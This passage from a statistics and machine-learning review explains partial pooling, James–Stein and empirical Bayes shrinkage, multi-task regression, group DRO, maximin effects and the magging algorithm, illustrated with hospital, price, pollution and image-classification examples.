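*Empirical Bayes* methods use this formula with $\tau^2$ estimated from the data. The separate estimates vary because of both true differences and random error, so their variance around the common mean is $\tau^2 + s$. Subtracting $s$ from the observed variance gives an estimate of $\tau^2$. The James–Stein rule does almost the same thing, since its fraction $(K-3)s/\sum_j(\hat b_j-\hat m)^2$ is an unbiased estimate of $s/(\tau^2+s)$, the weight on the common mean. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) reviews Stein's rule as an empirical Bayes method.

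If hospital $k$ uses the average of all ten as the common mean and puts weight $w$ on its own fit, its expected squared error is

$$\frac{s}{K} + \left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)\big[w^2 s + (1-w)^2\tau^2\big]$$

The error equals the separate fit's at $w = 1$ and the average's at $w = 0$. In the running example, with ten hospitals and $s = 0.1$, the ideal weight is one third at $\tau^2 = 0.05$ and two thirds at $\tau^2 = 0.2$. These weights give errors of 0.04 and 0.07, in each case lower than both the separate fit's error and the average's.

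These figures assume the analyst knows $\tau^2$. Estimating it with the James–Stein rule adds $2s^2/\big(K(\tau^2+s)\big)$ to each hospital's error, or about 0.013 at $\tau^2 = 0.05$ and 0.007 at $\tau^2 = 0.2$. When the estimates lie very close together, the rule gives a hospital's own fit a negative weight, which moves its slope past the average to the other side. The *positive-part* version replaces negative weights with zero, which removes part of the added error.

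| True $\tau^2$ | Separate fit | Average | Ideal weight | James–Stein | Positive-part James–Stein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.04 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.065 | 0.063 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.077 | 0.076 |

At $\tau^2 = 0.05$, the error added by estimation cancels most of the advantage over plain averaging, and if the slopes are equal, averaging is clearly better. With a hundred hospitals, the added error at $\tau^2 = 0.05$ falls to about 0.001, and James–Stein has an error of 0.035, compared with 0.0505 for averaging.

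The weight doesn't have to be exact for partial pooling to help. A fixed weight of one half beats both the separate fit and the average whenever $\tau^2$ is between $s/3$ and $3s$. Even the ideal weight never reduces the error below half that of the better extreme, so an analyst who already knew which extreme was better would gain at most a factor of two. The larger practical benefit of partial pooling is that the analyst doesn't need to know which extreme is better.

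The weight on a hospital's own fit should depend on the hospital's size. At $\tau^2 = 0.05$, it should be 0.83 for a large hospital with an error variance of 0.01, compared with 0.33 for a small one with an error variance of 0.1.

Uncertainty about $\tau^2$ also affects the margin of error around a shrunken estimate, and *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives an interval that corrects for it. In a case like the baseball data, with 17 other players, the corrected interval for an estimate two standard errors from the centre is about 60% longer than the interval that treats the estimated weight as exact.

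### House prices and inflation

Pesaran and colleagues found that methods between the two extremes worked better than either extreme for forecasting house prices, and they also tested these methods on consumer prices. Their house-price data run from 1975 to 2023. They forecast each metropolitan area's inflation-adjusted price change in the next quarter from the latest change in that area, in areas within 100 miles, in its region and in the whole country. They fitted each model to the previous 60 quarters and made 128 forecasts per area. The consumer-price data cover 187 components of the US index monthly from 1967 to 2022, and they fitted these models to the previous 60 months.

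Their empirical Bayes method extends the weight above to several coefficients:

$$\hat\beta_k^{\text{EB}} = W_k\hat\beta_k + (I - W_k)\hat m, \qquad W_k = \big(I + \hat V_k\hat\Omega^{-1}\big)^{-1}$$

Here $\hat V_k$ is the estimated error covariance of area $k$'s own coefficients $\hat\beta_k$, and $\hat\Omega$ describes how much coefficients differ between areas. With one coefficient, these correspond to $s$ and $\tau^2$, respectively. They also tested averaging the separate and pooled forecasts themselves, with either one weight for all series or a different weight for each.

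The table shows results for five of the eight methods. Errors are average squared errors relative to separate fits, and "worst" is the share of series for which a method was the least accurate of the eight.

| Method | House prices: error | Beats separate fit | Worst | Inflation: error | Beats separate fit | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fits | 1 | – | 57% | 1 | – | 44% |
| Pooled fit | 0.920 | 61% | 16% | 0.878 | 44% | 40% |
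| Empirical Bayes | 0.901 | 94% | 0.3% | 0.892 | 98% | 0% |
| Combination, shared weight | 0.920 | 94% | 0% | 0.930 | 73% | 0% |
| Combination, separate weights | 0.921 | 94% | 0.6% | 0.897 | 97% | 0% |

For house prices, empirical Bayes had the lowest average error. For inflation, the pooled fit had a slightly lower average error than empirical Bayes but was less accurate than separate fits in more than half of the series, so its gains must have been large in some series and its losses spread over many others. In tests on individual inflation series, pooling was significantly more accurate than separate fitting in 35 series and significantly less accurate in 60. Empirical Bayes was more reliable, with significantly higher accuracy than separate fitting in 134 series and significantly lower accuracy in none.

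Pesaran and colleagues compute $\hat\Omega$ from the raw spread of the separate fits, without subtracting random error. This overstates the true differences and so leaves too much weight on each series' own fit. In the hospital example at $\tau^2 = 0.05$, the same choice would give each hospital's own fit a weight of about 0.6 instead of one third. The method is somewhat less accurate when the series are similar, but it stays closer to the separate fits when they differ, which may help explain why it so rarely lost.

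When the inputs were close to their past averages, where pooling lost its advantage, its error was 16% higher than that of separate fits for house prices and 1% higher for inflation. The reason is visible in a model with an intercept and one input. For an input value $x$, estimation adds roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(1 + \frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{v}\right)$$

to the separate fit's squared error, where $T$ is the number of past periods, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance, and $\bar x$ and $v$ the mean and variance of the past inputs. At $x = \bar x$ the second part vanishes. The separate fit then needs only the series' own average outcome, which 60 observations estimate fairly well, while the pooled fit still has a bias from using other series' coefficients. Empirical Bayes still had a slightly lower average error than separate fits in these periods, by 4% for house prices and 1% for inflation,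 but it beat them in only 52% of areas and 65% of inflation series.

Pesaran and colleagues simulated 100 series whose coefficients differed strongly and forecast them with inputs one standard deviation from the mean. With 20 past periods, the pooled fit's error was 5% higher than that of separate fits, and the error of empirical Bayes was 12% lower. With 100 periods, the pooled fit's error was 57% higher, and empirical Bayes had practically the same error as separate fits because its weight on each series' own fit had grown close to 1.

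### Penalties that limit the movement

Proportional shrinkage moves unusual environments the most, as it did Clemente. Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, developed a regression method, ARMUL, that limits this movement. Multi-task learning means fitting several related models at once. ARMUL fits all the hospitals' coefficients $\beta_k$ together with a shared centre $\gamma$ by minimizing

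$$\sum_k n_k\left[\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i\big(y_{ki} - x_{ki}^\top\beta_k\big)^2 + \lambda_k\,\|\beta_k - \gamma\|\right]$$

The first part measures how badly each formula fits its own hospital's $n_k$ records. The second penalizes the distance between the hospital's coefficients and the centre. Setting $\lambda_k = 0$ gives separate fitting, and a very large $\lambda_k$ gives pooling. The theory suggests making $\lambda_k$ proportional to $\sqrt{d/n_k}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, which leaves the analyst one constant to choose.

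The penalty uses the unsquared distance. A squared penalty would shrink estimates proportionally, as in the James–Stein rule. When estimating means, the unsquared penalty moves each estimate toward the centre by at most $\lambda$, and estimates already within $\lambda$ of the centre become equal to it. Suppose the centre is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.3. Hospitals with estimates of 0.8 and 1.2 then both get 1, while a hospital with an estimate of 2.5 gets 2.2. Proportional shrinkage with a weight of one third on each hospital's own estimate would give that last hospital 1.5. The unsquared penalty also limits how much distant estimates can shift the centre, whereas a single extreme hospital can shift an ordinary average by any amount.

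Duan and Wang prove an error bound that holds without prior knowledge of how similar the environments are. Suppose all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true means lie within a distance $\delta$ of some common value, and the others can be anywhere. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the average squared error is then at most

$$\frac{s}{K} + \min(\delta^2, s) + \varepsilon s$$

The first term is the random error of an average over all $K$ environments. The second is the error caused by real differences between environments, and it stops growing once it reaches the separate fit's error. The third is the error added by not knowing which environments are outliers. Up to the logarithmic factor, no method can achieve a better rate across all such cases. Without outliers, the bound has the same order as the error of pooling or separate fitting, whichever is smaller, but neither method achieves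 the best rate when there are outliers.

The bound also limits negative transfer, since even an outlier's error is at most of the same order as the largest error among the separate fits. If an outlier's data are corrupted, no method can make its own estimate reliable, but the guarantee for the similar environments still holds.

"No worse than separate fitting" is therefore a statement about orders of magnitude, and the constants can be large. With ten environments, the $\lambda$ in the proof allows an estimate to move by more than 17 standard errors, which would hardly restrain the estimates in practice. An analyst also can't compute the bound from the data to see how much the method has helped, because estimating $\delta^2$ involves an error of about the same size as $s$, the largest value the bound can take, again up to a logarithmic factor.

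### Inputs that barely vary

For regression, the guarantee also requires every combination of inputs to vary enough within each hospital for the data to determine its coefficient. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $\Sigma_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i x_{ki}x_{ki}^\top$ must not be close to zero. This condition often fails when there are many inputs or when some of them move together. Kim (2026), in *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds*, points out that prediction shouldn't need it. If two blood values always rise and fall together, the data can't determine their separate coefficients, but the predictions can still be accurate.

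Kim therefore changes how the penalty measures distance:

$$\|\beta_k - \gamma\|_{\Sigma_k} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i\big(x_{ki}^\top(\beta_k - \gamma)\big)^2}$$

This is the typical difference between the two formulas' predictions for the hospital's own patients. Coefficients that hardly affect those predictions now hardly affect the penalty. With $n$ records per hospital and noise variance 1, the new method's squared prediction error on those patients' inputs is at most of order $d/n$, up to a logarithmic factor, which is the same rate as separate fitting. This bound holds however different the hospitals are and however little some inputs vary.

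Doing better than this rate still requires some overlap in what the hospitals' data can reveal. Kim measures it with a number $B$. No combination of inputs may vary more than $B$ times as much at one hospital as it does on average across the similar hospitals. For the similar hospitals, the error bound is then of order

$$\frac{Bd}{Kn} + \min\left(B\delta^2, \frac{d}{n}\right) + B^2\varepsilon^2\frac{d}{n}$$

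If each hospital's data are informative about different inputs, $B$ is close to $K$, and the first term alone is as large as the separate fit's error. In a simulation where half the environments were outliers, the new method was the most accurate at $B = 5$. At higher values of $B$, separate fitting was the most accurate, and the new method was nearly as accurate.

Kim also tested the method on motion data from 30 volunteers who wore a smartphone at the waist. Each volunteer was an environment with about 343 records of 561 inputs each, and the task was to tell standing from other activities. On held-out records from the same volunteers, the method misclassified 1.25%, compared with 4.67% for separate fits, 5.24% for ARMUL and 7.61% for the pooled fit.

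Each volunteer has fewer records than inputs, so the condition behind ARMUL's guarantee fails, and here ARMUL did slightly worse than separate fitting. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ARMUL, since Kim left out the dimension reduction that Duan and Wang had applied to these data. Kim's theory doesn't explain the new method's large lead either, because the estimated $B$ was about 30, the number of volunteers, and at that value the bound guarantees no improvement over separate fits.

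### Environments without a fit of their own

These guarantees apply only to environments that supplied training data. An eleventh hospital without records gets only the common centre, so its expected error is the same as with plain averaging. Even a few patients with known outcomes would change this, because the hospital would then have its own noisy estimate.

A kidney example in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows how estimates differ for people with and without a measurement. Doctors measured the kidney function of 157 healthy volunteers, and the scores fell with age. The only 55-year-old volunteer scored −0.01, while the fitted line gives −1.46 at that age. The analyst can shrink each score toward the line instead of toward one average. If the noise variance is 1, the volunteer's own score gets a weight of about 0.70, and the estimate is −0.45. A new 55-year-old donor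 without a measurement gets the line's value of −1.46.

Similarly, if slopes vary with a known feature of hospitals, such as size, a line fitted to the slopes against that feature can give the eleventh hospital a better centre than the overall average. But using the line still assumes that the new hospital follows the same pattern as the others. Suppose its admission policy is unlike any of theirs and its slope differs from their average by 1, more than four standard deviations at $\tau^2 = 0.05$. Using the average would then give a squared error of about 1, ten times that of a typical separate fit. One could not predict this from the spread among the ten observed hospitals, and the same problem arises at a hospital already in the data if its policy changes after the records end.

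## Guarding against the worst mixture of environments

Partial pooling helps little when an eleventh hospital's slope lies far from the average of the other ten. A more cautious approach assumes only that the new hospital's patients behave like a mixture of the patients already seen, in unknown proportions. For example, nine in ten of them might resemble patients at hospital 2 and the rest patients at hospital 7, or all of them might resemble patients at hospital 4. The analyst then chooses the formula whose worst performance across all possible mixtures is best.

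### Group DRO and the maximin effect

*Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) applies this idea to the risk. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, define the possible targets as all mixtures $\sum_k q_k P_k$. Here $P_k$ is the joint distribution of inputs and outcome at hospital $k$, and the weights $q_k$ are nonnegative and add up to one. Group DRO chooses the predictor that solves

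$$\min_f \max_q \sum_k q_k R_k(f) = \min_f \max_k R_k(f)$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average of risks cannot exceed the largest of them. Minimizing the worst risk over infinitely many mixtures is therefore the same problem as minimizing the largest of the ten hospitals' risks. Unlike the pooled fit, group DRO moves the weight to the hospitals with the highest risk, so a hospital with 50 patients can affect the fit as much as one with 5,000.

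However, a hospital with unpredictable patients can dominate the maximum whatever the formula. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data*, use *explained variance* instead:

$$V_k(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_k[Y^2] - \mathbb{E}_k\big[(Y - X^\top\beta)^2\big]$$

With $Y$ measured from its mean, $V_k$ is how much better the formula does than predicting the mean stay for everyone. It is negative if the formula does worse. The *maximin effect* is the coefficient vector that makes the smallest $V_k$ across the hospitals as large as possible.

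Suppose the relation is linear with true coefficients $b_k$, and the inputs have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ everywhere. The noise then cancels:

$$V_k(\beta) = 2\beta^\top\Sigma b_k - \beta^\top\Sigma\beta$$

### Why the answer is the point nearest to zero

The *convex hull* of the hospitals' coefficient vectors is the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that sum to one. For two vectors, it is the line segment between them. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the maximin effect is the point $\beta^*$ in the hull that minimizes $\beta^\top\Sigma\beta$. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, this is the point closest to zero in Euclidean distance.

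The proof takes two steps. First, start at $\beta^*$ and move a small fraction $t$ of the way toward some $b_k$. The new point is still in the hull, and its squared distance from zero has changed by $2t\,\beta^{*\top}\Sigma(b_k - \beta^*)$ plus a term in $t^2$. If the first term were negative, a small enough step would lead closer to zero, which is impossible because $\beta^*$ is already the nearest point. So $\beta^{*\top}\Sigma b_k \ge \beta^{*\top}\Sigma\beta^*$, and at every hospital

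$$V_k(\beta^*) = 2\beta^{*\top}\Sigma b_k - \beta^{*\top}\Sigma\beta^* \ge \beta^{*\top}\Sigma\beta^*$$

Second, no other formula can guarantee more. Write $\beta^*$ as the weighted average $\sum_k w_k b_k$. For any $\beta$, the smallest $V_k(\beta)$ is at most the average of all of them under the same weights, and that average is

$$\sum_k w_k V_k(\beta) = \beta^{*\top}\Sigma\beta^* - (\beta-\beta^*)^\top\Sigma(\beta-\beta^*)$$

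This is largest at $\beta = \beta^*$, where it equals the guarantee from the first step.

With a single input, the maximin effect is the slope closest to zero if all slopes have the same sign, and zero if they don't.

The guarantee also covers many hospitals that are not mixtures of the old ones. By the first step, a new hospital with coefficients $b$ has explained variance $2\beta^{*\top}\Sigma b - \beta^{*\top}\Sigma\beta^*$, which depends on $b$ only through $\beta^{*\top}\Sigma b$. If there is a single input and the hospitals' slopes are positive and come from one continuous distribution, the eleventh hospital's slope lies between the smallest and largest of the first ten with probability 9/11, but the guarantee only requires it to exceed the smallest, which has probability 10/11.

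### Three criteria on one example

Suppose two hospitals record the same two uncorrelated inputs, each with unit variance. The first input has the same effect on length of stay in both hospitals, while the second lengthens stays in the first hospital and shortens them in the second. The coefficients are $(1, 0.8)$ in the first hospital and $(1, -0.6)$ in the second. The point nearest to zero on the segment between them is $(1, 0)$, the average with weight 3/7 on the first hospital and 4/7 on the second.

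| Formula | Coefficients | Explained variance, hospital 1 | Explained variance, hospital 2 | Excess risk, hospital 1 | Excess risk, hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Plain average | (1, 0.1) | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Hospital 1's own fit | (1, 0.8) | 1.64 | −0.60 | 0 | 1.96 |
| Hospital 2's own fit | (1, −0.6) | −0.32 | 1.36 | 1.96 | 0 |

Each hospital's own fit does worse at the other hospital than predicting the mean. The plain average explains slightly more variance on average than the maximin effect, but less at the second hospital.

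*Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Bühlmann and Guo, 2023) compares explained variance with two other worst-case criteria. *Minimax regret* minimizes the largest excess risk. Its solution is the centre of the smallest ball containing all the coefficient vectors, so with two hospitals it is always the midpoint, here $(1, 0.1)$.

The third criterion is worst-case squared error, which adds each hospital's noise variance $\sigma_k^2$ to its excess risk. With two hospitals, it gives the first one the weight

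$$q_1 = \frac12 + \frac{\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2}{2\,(b_1-b_2)^\top\Sigma(b_1-b_2)}$$

cut off at 0 and 1. (The formula printed by Wang and colleagues lacks the 2 in the denominator, but their more general result implies it.) The squared distance between the two vectors is 1.96, so once the noise variances differ by more than that, the criterion simply returns the noisier hospital's own fit. With noise variances of 3 and 1, for example, it chooses $(1, 0.8)$ and leaves the second hospital worse off than with no formula at all.

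Choosing between explained variance and regret is harder because they use different benchmarks. Meinshausen and Bühlmann find the mean an appealing benchmark because an analyst would want to do at least as well as a constant prediction. They also show that replacing the mean with the pooled fit makes the problem trivial. Any change to the pooled fit makes predictions worse for some possible mixture, so the most cautious choice is to leave it unchanged.

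An unusual hospital also affects the criteria differently. If a third hospital has coefficients $(1, 10)$, the maximin effect stays at $(1, 0)$, but the minimax-regret formula becomes $(1, 4.7)$, whose explained variance at the second hospital is about −27. Meinshausen and Bühlmann call this property of the maximin effect robustness, since a new environment either leaves the effect unchanged or moves it closer to zero. This also means that one hospital can reduce the effect to zero. If the third hospital has coefficients $(-1, 0)$ instead, the hull contains zero and the maximin formula predicts the mean for everyone.

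### The magging algorithm

Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2014), in *Magging*, turn the geometric result into a simple algorithm. The name is short for "maximin aggregating", and the method works as follows:

1. Fit a regression to each hospital's records separately, which gives $\hat b_1, \dots, \hat b_K$.
2. Apply all $K$ formulas to the same $n$ input records and average the products of their predictions, $H_{jk} = \frac1n\sum_i (x_i^\top\hat b_j)(x_i^\top\hat b_k)$.
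3. Find the weights $w$ that minimize $w^\top H w$, subject to $w_k \ge 0$ and $\sum_k w_k = 1$.
4. Average the coefficients with these weights.

The third step is a quadratic program with only $K$ unknowns, which standard software solves quickly. In the two-hospital example, $H$ has 1.64 and 1.36 on its diagonal and 0.52 elsewhere, and the solution is again 3/7 and 4/7.

Stacking, another common way to combine separate fits, chooses the weights that best predict the outcomes across all records, so large hospitals have more influence. Magging uses outcomes only in the first step, then chooses the weights that make the combined predictions smallest. No choice of weights changes an effect that is the same in every hospital, but effects with opposite signs can cancel.

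Bühlmann and Meinshausen illustrate this with 50 simulated recordings. Each contained the same two-frequency signal, plus noise and seven other frequencies with random timing. Neither pooling nor plain averaging recovered the common signal well, but magging came quite close.

The original maximin estimator works directly on the records instead of on finished fits. Meinshausen and Bühlmann used it to forecast the euro-dollar exchange rate one minute ahead from the last five minutes of returns on twelve financial futures. Although the training data had more than half a million observations for 60 coefficients, the pooled fit did well only early in the training period and did much worse on later test data. The maximin estimator, with the training period split into three equal blocks, performed about as well on the test data as in training. This example uses one series and one train-test split,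 so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

Neither method needs known groups. The analyst can use consecutive blocks for time series and random subsamples in other cases. Random subsamples work only if nearly all the records in some of them happen to follow the same relation. Suppose 1% of records are outliers and the analyst wants a 95% chance of at least one subsample with no outliers. Seven subsamples are enough if each has 100 records, but the analyst needs about 69,000 subsamples if each has 1,000.

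### How much data worst-case protection needs

Magging is only as accurate as its separate fits. Bühlmann and Meinshausen bound its squared distance from the true maximin effect, measured in predictions, by

$$6\eta_1 + 4\eta_2\kappa^2$$

Here $\eta_1$ is the largest squared error among the separate fits, $\eta_2$ is the largest error in any entry of the estimated input covariances, and $\kappa$ limits the total size of the coefficients. For the original estimator, Meinshausen and Bühlmann show that the loss in guaranteed explained variance shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n/K}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $n/K$ is the number of records per hospital. Spreading the same records over more hospitals therefore weakens the bound.

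With few records per hospital, magging is also biased toward zero, because it treats random error as real differences between hospitals. Suppose all ten hospitals have a slope of exactly 1 and each separate fit has error variance 0.1, as in the running example. Magging picks the smallest of the ten estimates, which is about 0.51 on average. The plain average has no bias and a standard error of 0.1. With a hundred times as many records, magging still gives about 0.95 on average. Magging is therefore a poor choice when the hospitals are similar and have little data.

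Research on *multi-distribution learning* gives a more favourable result for a single predictor. Let $d$ measure the complexity of the permitted formulas, roughly the number of coefficients, and let $\varepsilon$ be the tolerated excess error. Learning a separate predictor for each of $k$ distributions takes about $dk/\varepsilon^2$ records in total. Learning one predictor whose worst-case error across the distributions is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable takes only about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Intuitively, about $d/\varepsilon^2$ records are needed to determine the predictor, and about $1/\varepsilon^2$ from each distribution to check its error there. With 50 coefficients and ten hospitals, one predictor takes about $60/\varepsilon^2$ records, compared with $500/\varepsilon^2$ for separate predictors.

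To get this saving, a learner must be able to collect more records from the hospitals where the current predictor does badly. An analyst with ten fixed files cannot do this. Magging does not get the saving either, because it has to estimate all the coefficients for every hospital.

### Using the target's inputs

The eleventh hospital may have no known outcomes yet, but it often has records of its patients' inputs. *Transfer Learning with Multi-source Data* (Guo, 2020) uses these records to adapt the maximin effect to the target. The geometric result still holds, with $\Sigma$ now describing the target's inputs. The training hospitals may all have different input distributions, as long as a linear model is correct at each one.

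The answer can therefore depend on the target even if no hospital's coefficients change. In the two-hospital example, suppose the inputs have a correlation of 0.5 at the target. The squared length of a point $(1, t)$ is then $1 + t + t^2$, which is smallest at $t = -0.5$. The maximin effect becomes $(1, -0.5)$ and explains 0.75 whichever hospital's relation holds at the target. The old answer $(1, 0)$ would explain 1.8 under the first hospital's relation but 0.4 under the second's.

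Wang and colleagues extend the method to any learner, including random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. They fit a predictor $f_k$ at each source and average the products $f_j(X)f_k(X)$ over the target's inputs. The quadratic program then gives the weights for averaging the predictors. The hospitals can share fitted models instead of patient records. However, estimating density ratios for the correction below also requires sending the target's inputs to the hospitals.

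Flexible learners often make large errors, which carry over into the products and distort the weights. To correct this, Wang and colleagues split each source's records in half, fit a model on one half and use its errors on the other half to estimate the distortion. If the target's patients differ from the source's, they weight these errors by the density ratio between target and source. In simulations with three sources, the correction brought both the weights and the final predictor closer to the truth.

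They tested the method on fine-particle air pollution in Beijing, using weather measurements as inputs. Five monitoring stations supplied the training data and seven others served as targets. For each season from 2013 to 2016, they measured explained variance at the worst of the seven targets. The new method did best in all 16 seasons except winter 2015, when group DRO was slightly better. Pooling was among the least accurate methods in most seasons, even when they reweighted the records to match the target's weather. This suggests that the relation between weather and pollution differs across the city. The comparison with group DRO is less clear, because it used neural networks while the other methods used boosted trees.

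### Is the answer too cautious?

The main objection to worst-case methods is that they give up too much accuracy in ordinary cases. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's own illustration shows how large this loss can be. In their example, the first of two coefficients is always 1, and the second varies uniformly between −4 and 6. The maximin effect $(1, 0)$ always explains a variance of 1. The pooled coefficients $(1, 1)$ explain 2 on average, but they do worse than predicting the mean response whenever the second coefficient is negative, which is 40% of the time.

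The maximin slope also loses much accuracy if new hospitals are random draws from the same population as the old ones. In the running example, the slopes vary around 1 with $\tau^2 = 0.05$. If the analyst knew the ten slopes exactly, the maximin slope would be about 0.66 on average, and its expected squared error at an eleventh hospital would be 0.19, compared with 0.055 for the plain average. The maximin slope is better only for an analyst who doubts that the new hospital is a random draw, or who cares much more about bad cases than about typical ones.

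When the hull contains zero, the method does not use the inputs. Meinshausen and Bühlmann regard this as a useful warning. For any fitted formula, some relation that might hold at the target would make its predictions uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the outcome. The warning helps someone deciding whether to use a formula, but not someone who has to make a prediction anyway.

Wang and colleagues respond by restricting the mixture weights. If the analyst has reason to think the target is close to a particular mixture, the quadratic program can search only among weights near that mixture. Suppose two hospitals have slopes of 1 and −0.2 for a single input with unit variance. Without a restriction, the answer is a slope of zero. If the analyst is confident that the first hospital has at least half the weight in the target mixture, the possible slopes run from 0.4 to 1. The answer is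 then 0.4, and its explained variance is at least 0.16 for any target in that range. If the target instead matches the second hospital, the explained variance is −0.32.

A wrong restriction on the weights can therefore be worse than none. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, where the target drew 60% of its relation from one of four sources, keeping the weights close to equal gave less accurate predictions than leaving them unrestricted. At one Beijing station, equal weights improved predictions in some summers and worsened them in others. Restrictions based on a small labelled sample from the target did better in both cases.

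Being able to use such restrictions is also a practical reason to prefer explained variance to regret. Explained variance still gives a manageable quadratic program for any convex set of permitted weights, whereas regret can make the problem computationally intractable. If the permitted set is a small ball around the analyst's preferred mixture, measured by differences in predictions, the regret solution is that mixture itself regardless of the ball's size, so the analyst's uncertainty about the mixture doesn't affect the answer.

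### Confidence intervals for maximin effects

Random error in a maximin coefficient comes from both the separate fits and the estimated weights. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015), in *Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data*, derived the first confidence regions, using a normal approximation for both sources of error. The approximation requires that at least two environments have positive weight, that only one set of weights produces the maximin effect, and that no environment with zero weight would gain weight after an arbitrarily small change in its coefficients.

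Even when these conditions hold, the regions need a lot of data. In simulations with three inputs and three environments, the 95% regions contained the true effect 92% of the time with 100 records per environment and 95% with 500. With 80 inputs and 80 environments, they contained it only 38% of the time with 200 records and 92% with 4,000. Other simulations violated the conditions by giving all environments the same coefficients. With 200 or more records per environment, the regions were then too wide and contained the true effect at least 99% of the time. But when records were few relative to the number of inputs, the regions contained it only 33% of the time with 10 inputs and 15 records, and never with 80 inputs and 100 records, where the estimate had a large bias toward zero.

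Guo gives two reasons why the normal approximation fails. The first is that weights cannot be negative. If the second hospital's coefficients were $(1, 0)$ instead of $(1, -0.6)$, the first hospital's true weight would be exactly zero. Its estimate would be zero in about half of all samples and positive in the rest, so its distribution would be far from normal. The second reason is that the weights are unstable when the environments are similar. The formula for the weights then divides by a squared distance close to zero, so a small error in that distance changes them a lot. Guo finds that resampling methods such as the bootstrap also fail in these cases.

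To solve this, he draws many plausible versions of the matrix $H$, 500 by default, and computes the weights for each. He then builds an ordinary confidence interval for each set of weights, as if those weights were known, and takes the union of all the intervals. With enough draws, at least one set of weights is very close to the true weights, and its interval has nearly the right coverage. The union is wider than any single interval, but its length still shrinks at the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate.

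Guo applied this to yeast colonies growing in several media. Some genetic variants had a clear effect in one medium but no clear maximin effect, because their effect was absent or reversed in another. He interprets a clearly nonzero maximin coefficient as a sign that the input's effect has the same direction in every environment. This interpretation can be wrong when inputs are correlated. In the two-hospital example with a correlation of 0.5, the second input has a maximin coefficient of −0.5, although its effects in the two hospitals are 0.8 and −0.6.

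### Group DRO in neural networks

Most work on group DRO concerns classification with neural networks, which can't be solved with a quadratic program. Konti and colleagues trace the approach to papers from 2018 and 2019. The standard algorithm alternates between updating the group weights and updating the network. It first multiplies each group's weight by $\exp(\eta L_k)$, where $L_k$ is the group's current average loss and $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then adjusts the network to reduce the weighted loss. Groups with high losses gain weight until the network improves on them.

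Konti and colleagues also protect against limited shifts within each group, so the possible targets include more than mixtures of the groups. They predicted whether people in a US census dataset earned more than $50,000, with six groups defined by race and actual income. The training data had equal numbers at each education level, while the test data kept the natural proportions. In the worst group, ordinary pooled training was right for only 8% of people, compared with 56% for group DRO and 61% for the new method. The gap between the last two is modest, since they varied by about 4 and 6 points between runs.

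The gap was larger when they varied the mix of education levels in the test data. Group DRO then had a worst-group accuracy of 40–45%, compared with 60–63% for the new method. However, they report the new method's results at the best value of its extra tuning constant, which favours it. The figure for pooled training may be very low because about three quarters of the people in the data earned $50,000 or less, so a model can be right for most people while missing nearly all high earners.

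Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tested what happens when the target group is missing from the training data. They used three image collections in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the right answer. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the type of bird. In CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs, hair colour is related to gender. The third contains handwritten digits whose colour is misleading. From the four groups in each collection, they used three as training data and the minority group, in which the usual pattern fails, as the target.

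| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| Group DRO | 61.4% | 63.0% | 3.4% |
| Kim and colleagues | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| Kim and colleagues, tuned without target labels | 83.3% | 76.0% | 4.9% |
| Group DRO, also trained on the labelled target group | 90.6% | 89.3% | 73.1% |

Group DRO does well on Waterbirds and CelebA when the minority group is among its training groups, and much worse when it isn't. This fits the theory, since a missing group is generally not a mixture of the other three.

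The method of Kim and colleagues uses unlabelled target images but no group labels. It fits a classifier to each of ten random subsamples of the training data, then trains a final classifier against the worst mixture of their predictions, while also allowing the target's inputs to shift slightly. Each subsample is a fifth the size of the training data, so none is likely to consist of a single kind of image. The mixtures may therefore explain only part of the improvement, and the target images and the allowance for shifted inputs probably matter too. On the coloured digits, every method without labelled target images scored below 8%, far worse than guessing, presumably because the networks still relied on colour.

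## Relying only on relations that stay the same

The invariance approach uses differences between environments to identify which relations to distrust, whereas worst-case methods treat those differences as a danger. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Camels often stand on sand, so the background helps to tell the animals apart. Suppose 90% of the camels in one collection stand on sand, but only 60% in another. The link between background and animal then varies between the collections, while the link between body shape and animal stays the same. An analyst who compares the collections can therefore drop the background and keep the shape, but merging them would hide the difference.

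Requiring invariance is stricter than using the maximin effect. If an input's slope is 0.8 in one hospital and 0.5 in another, the maximin formula uses 0.5, while an invariant predictor may drop the input.

### Structural causal models

The usual reason to expect some relation to be the same everywhere is causal. A *structural causal model* has one equation for each variable:

$$z_j = f_j(\text{direct causes of } z_j,\; u_j)$$

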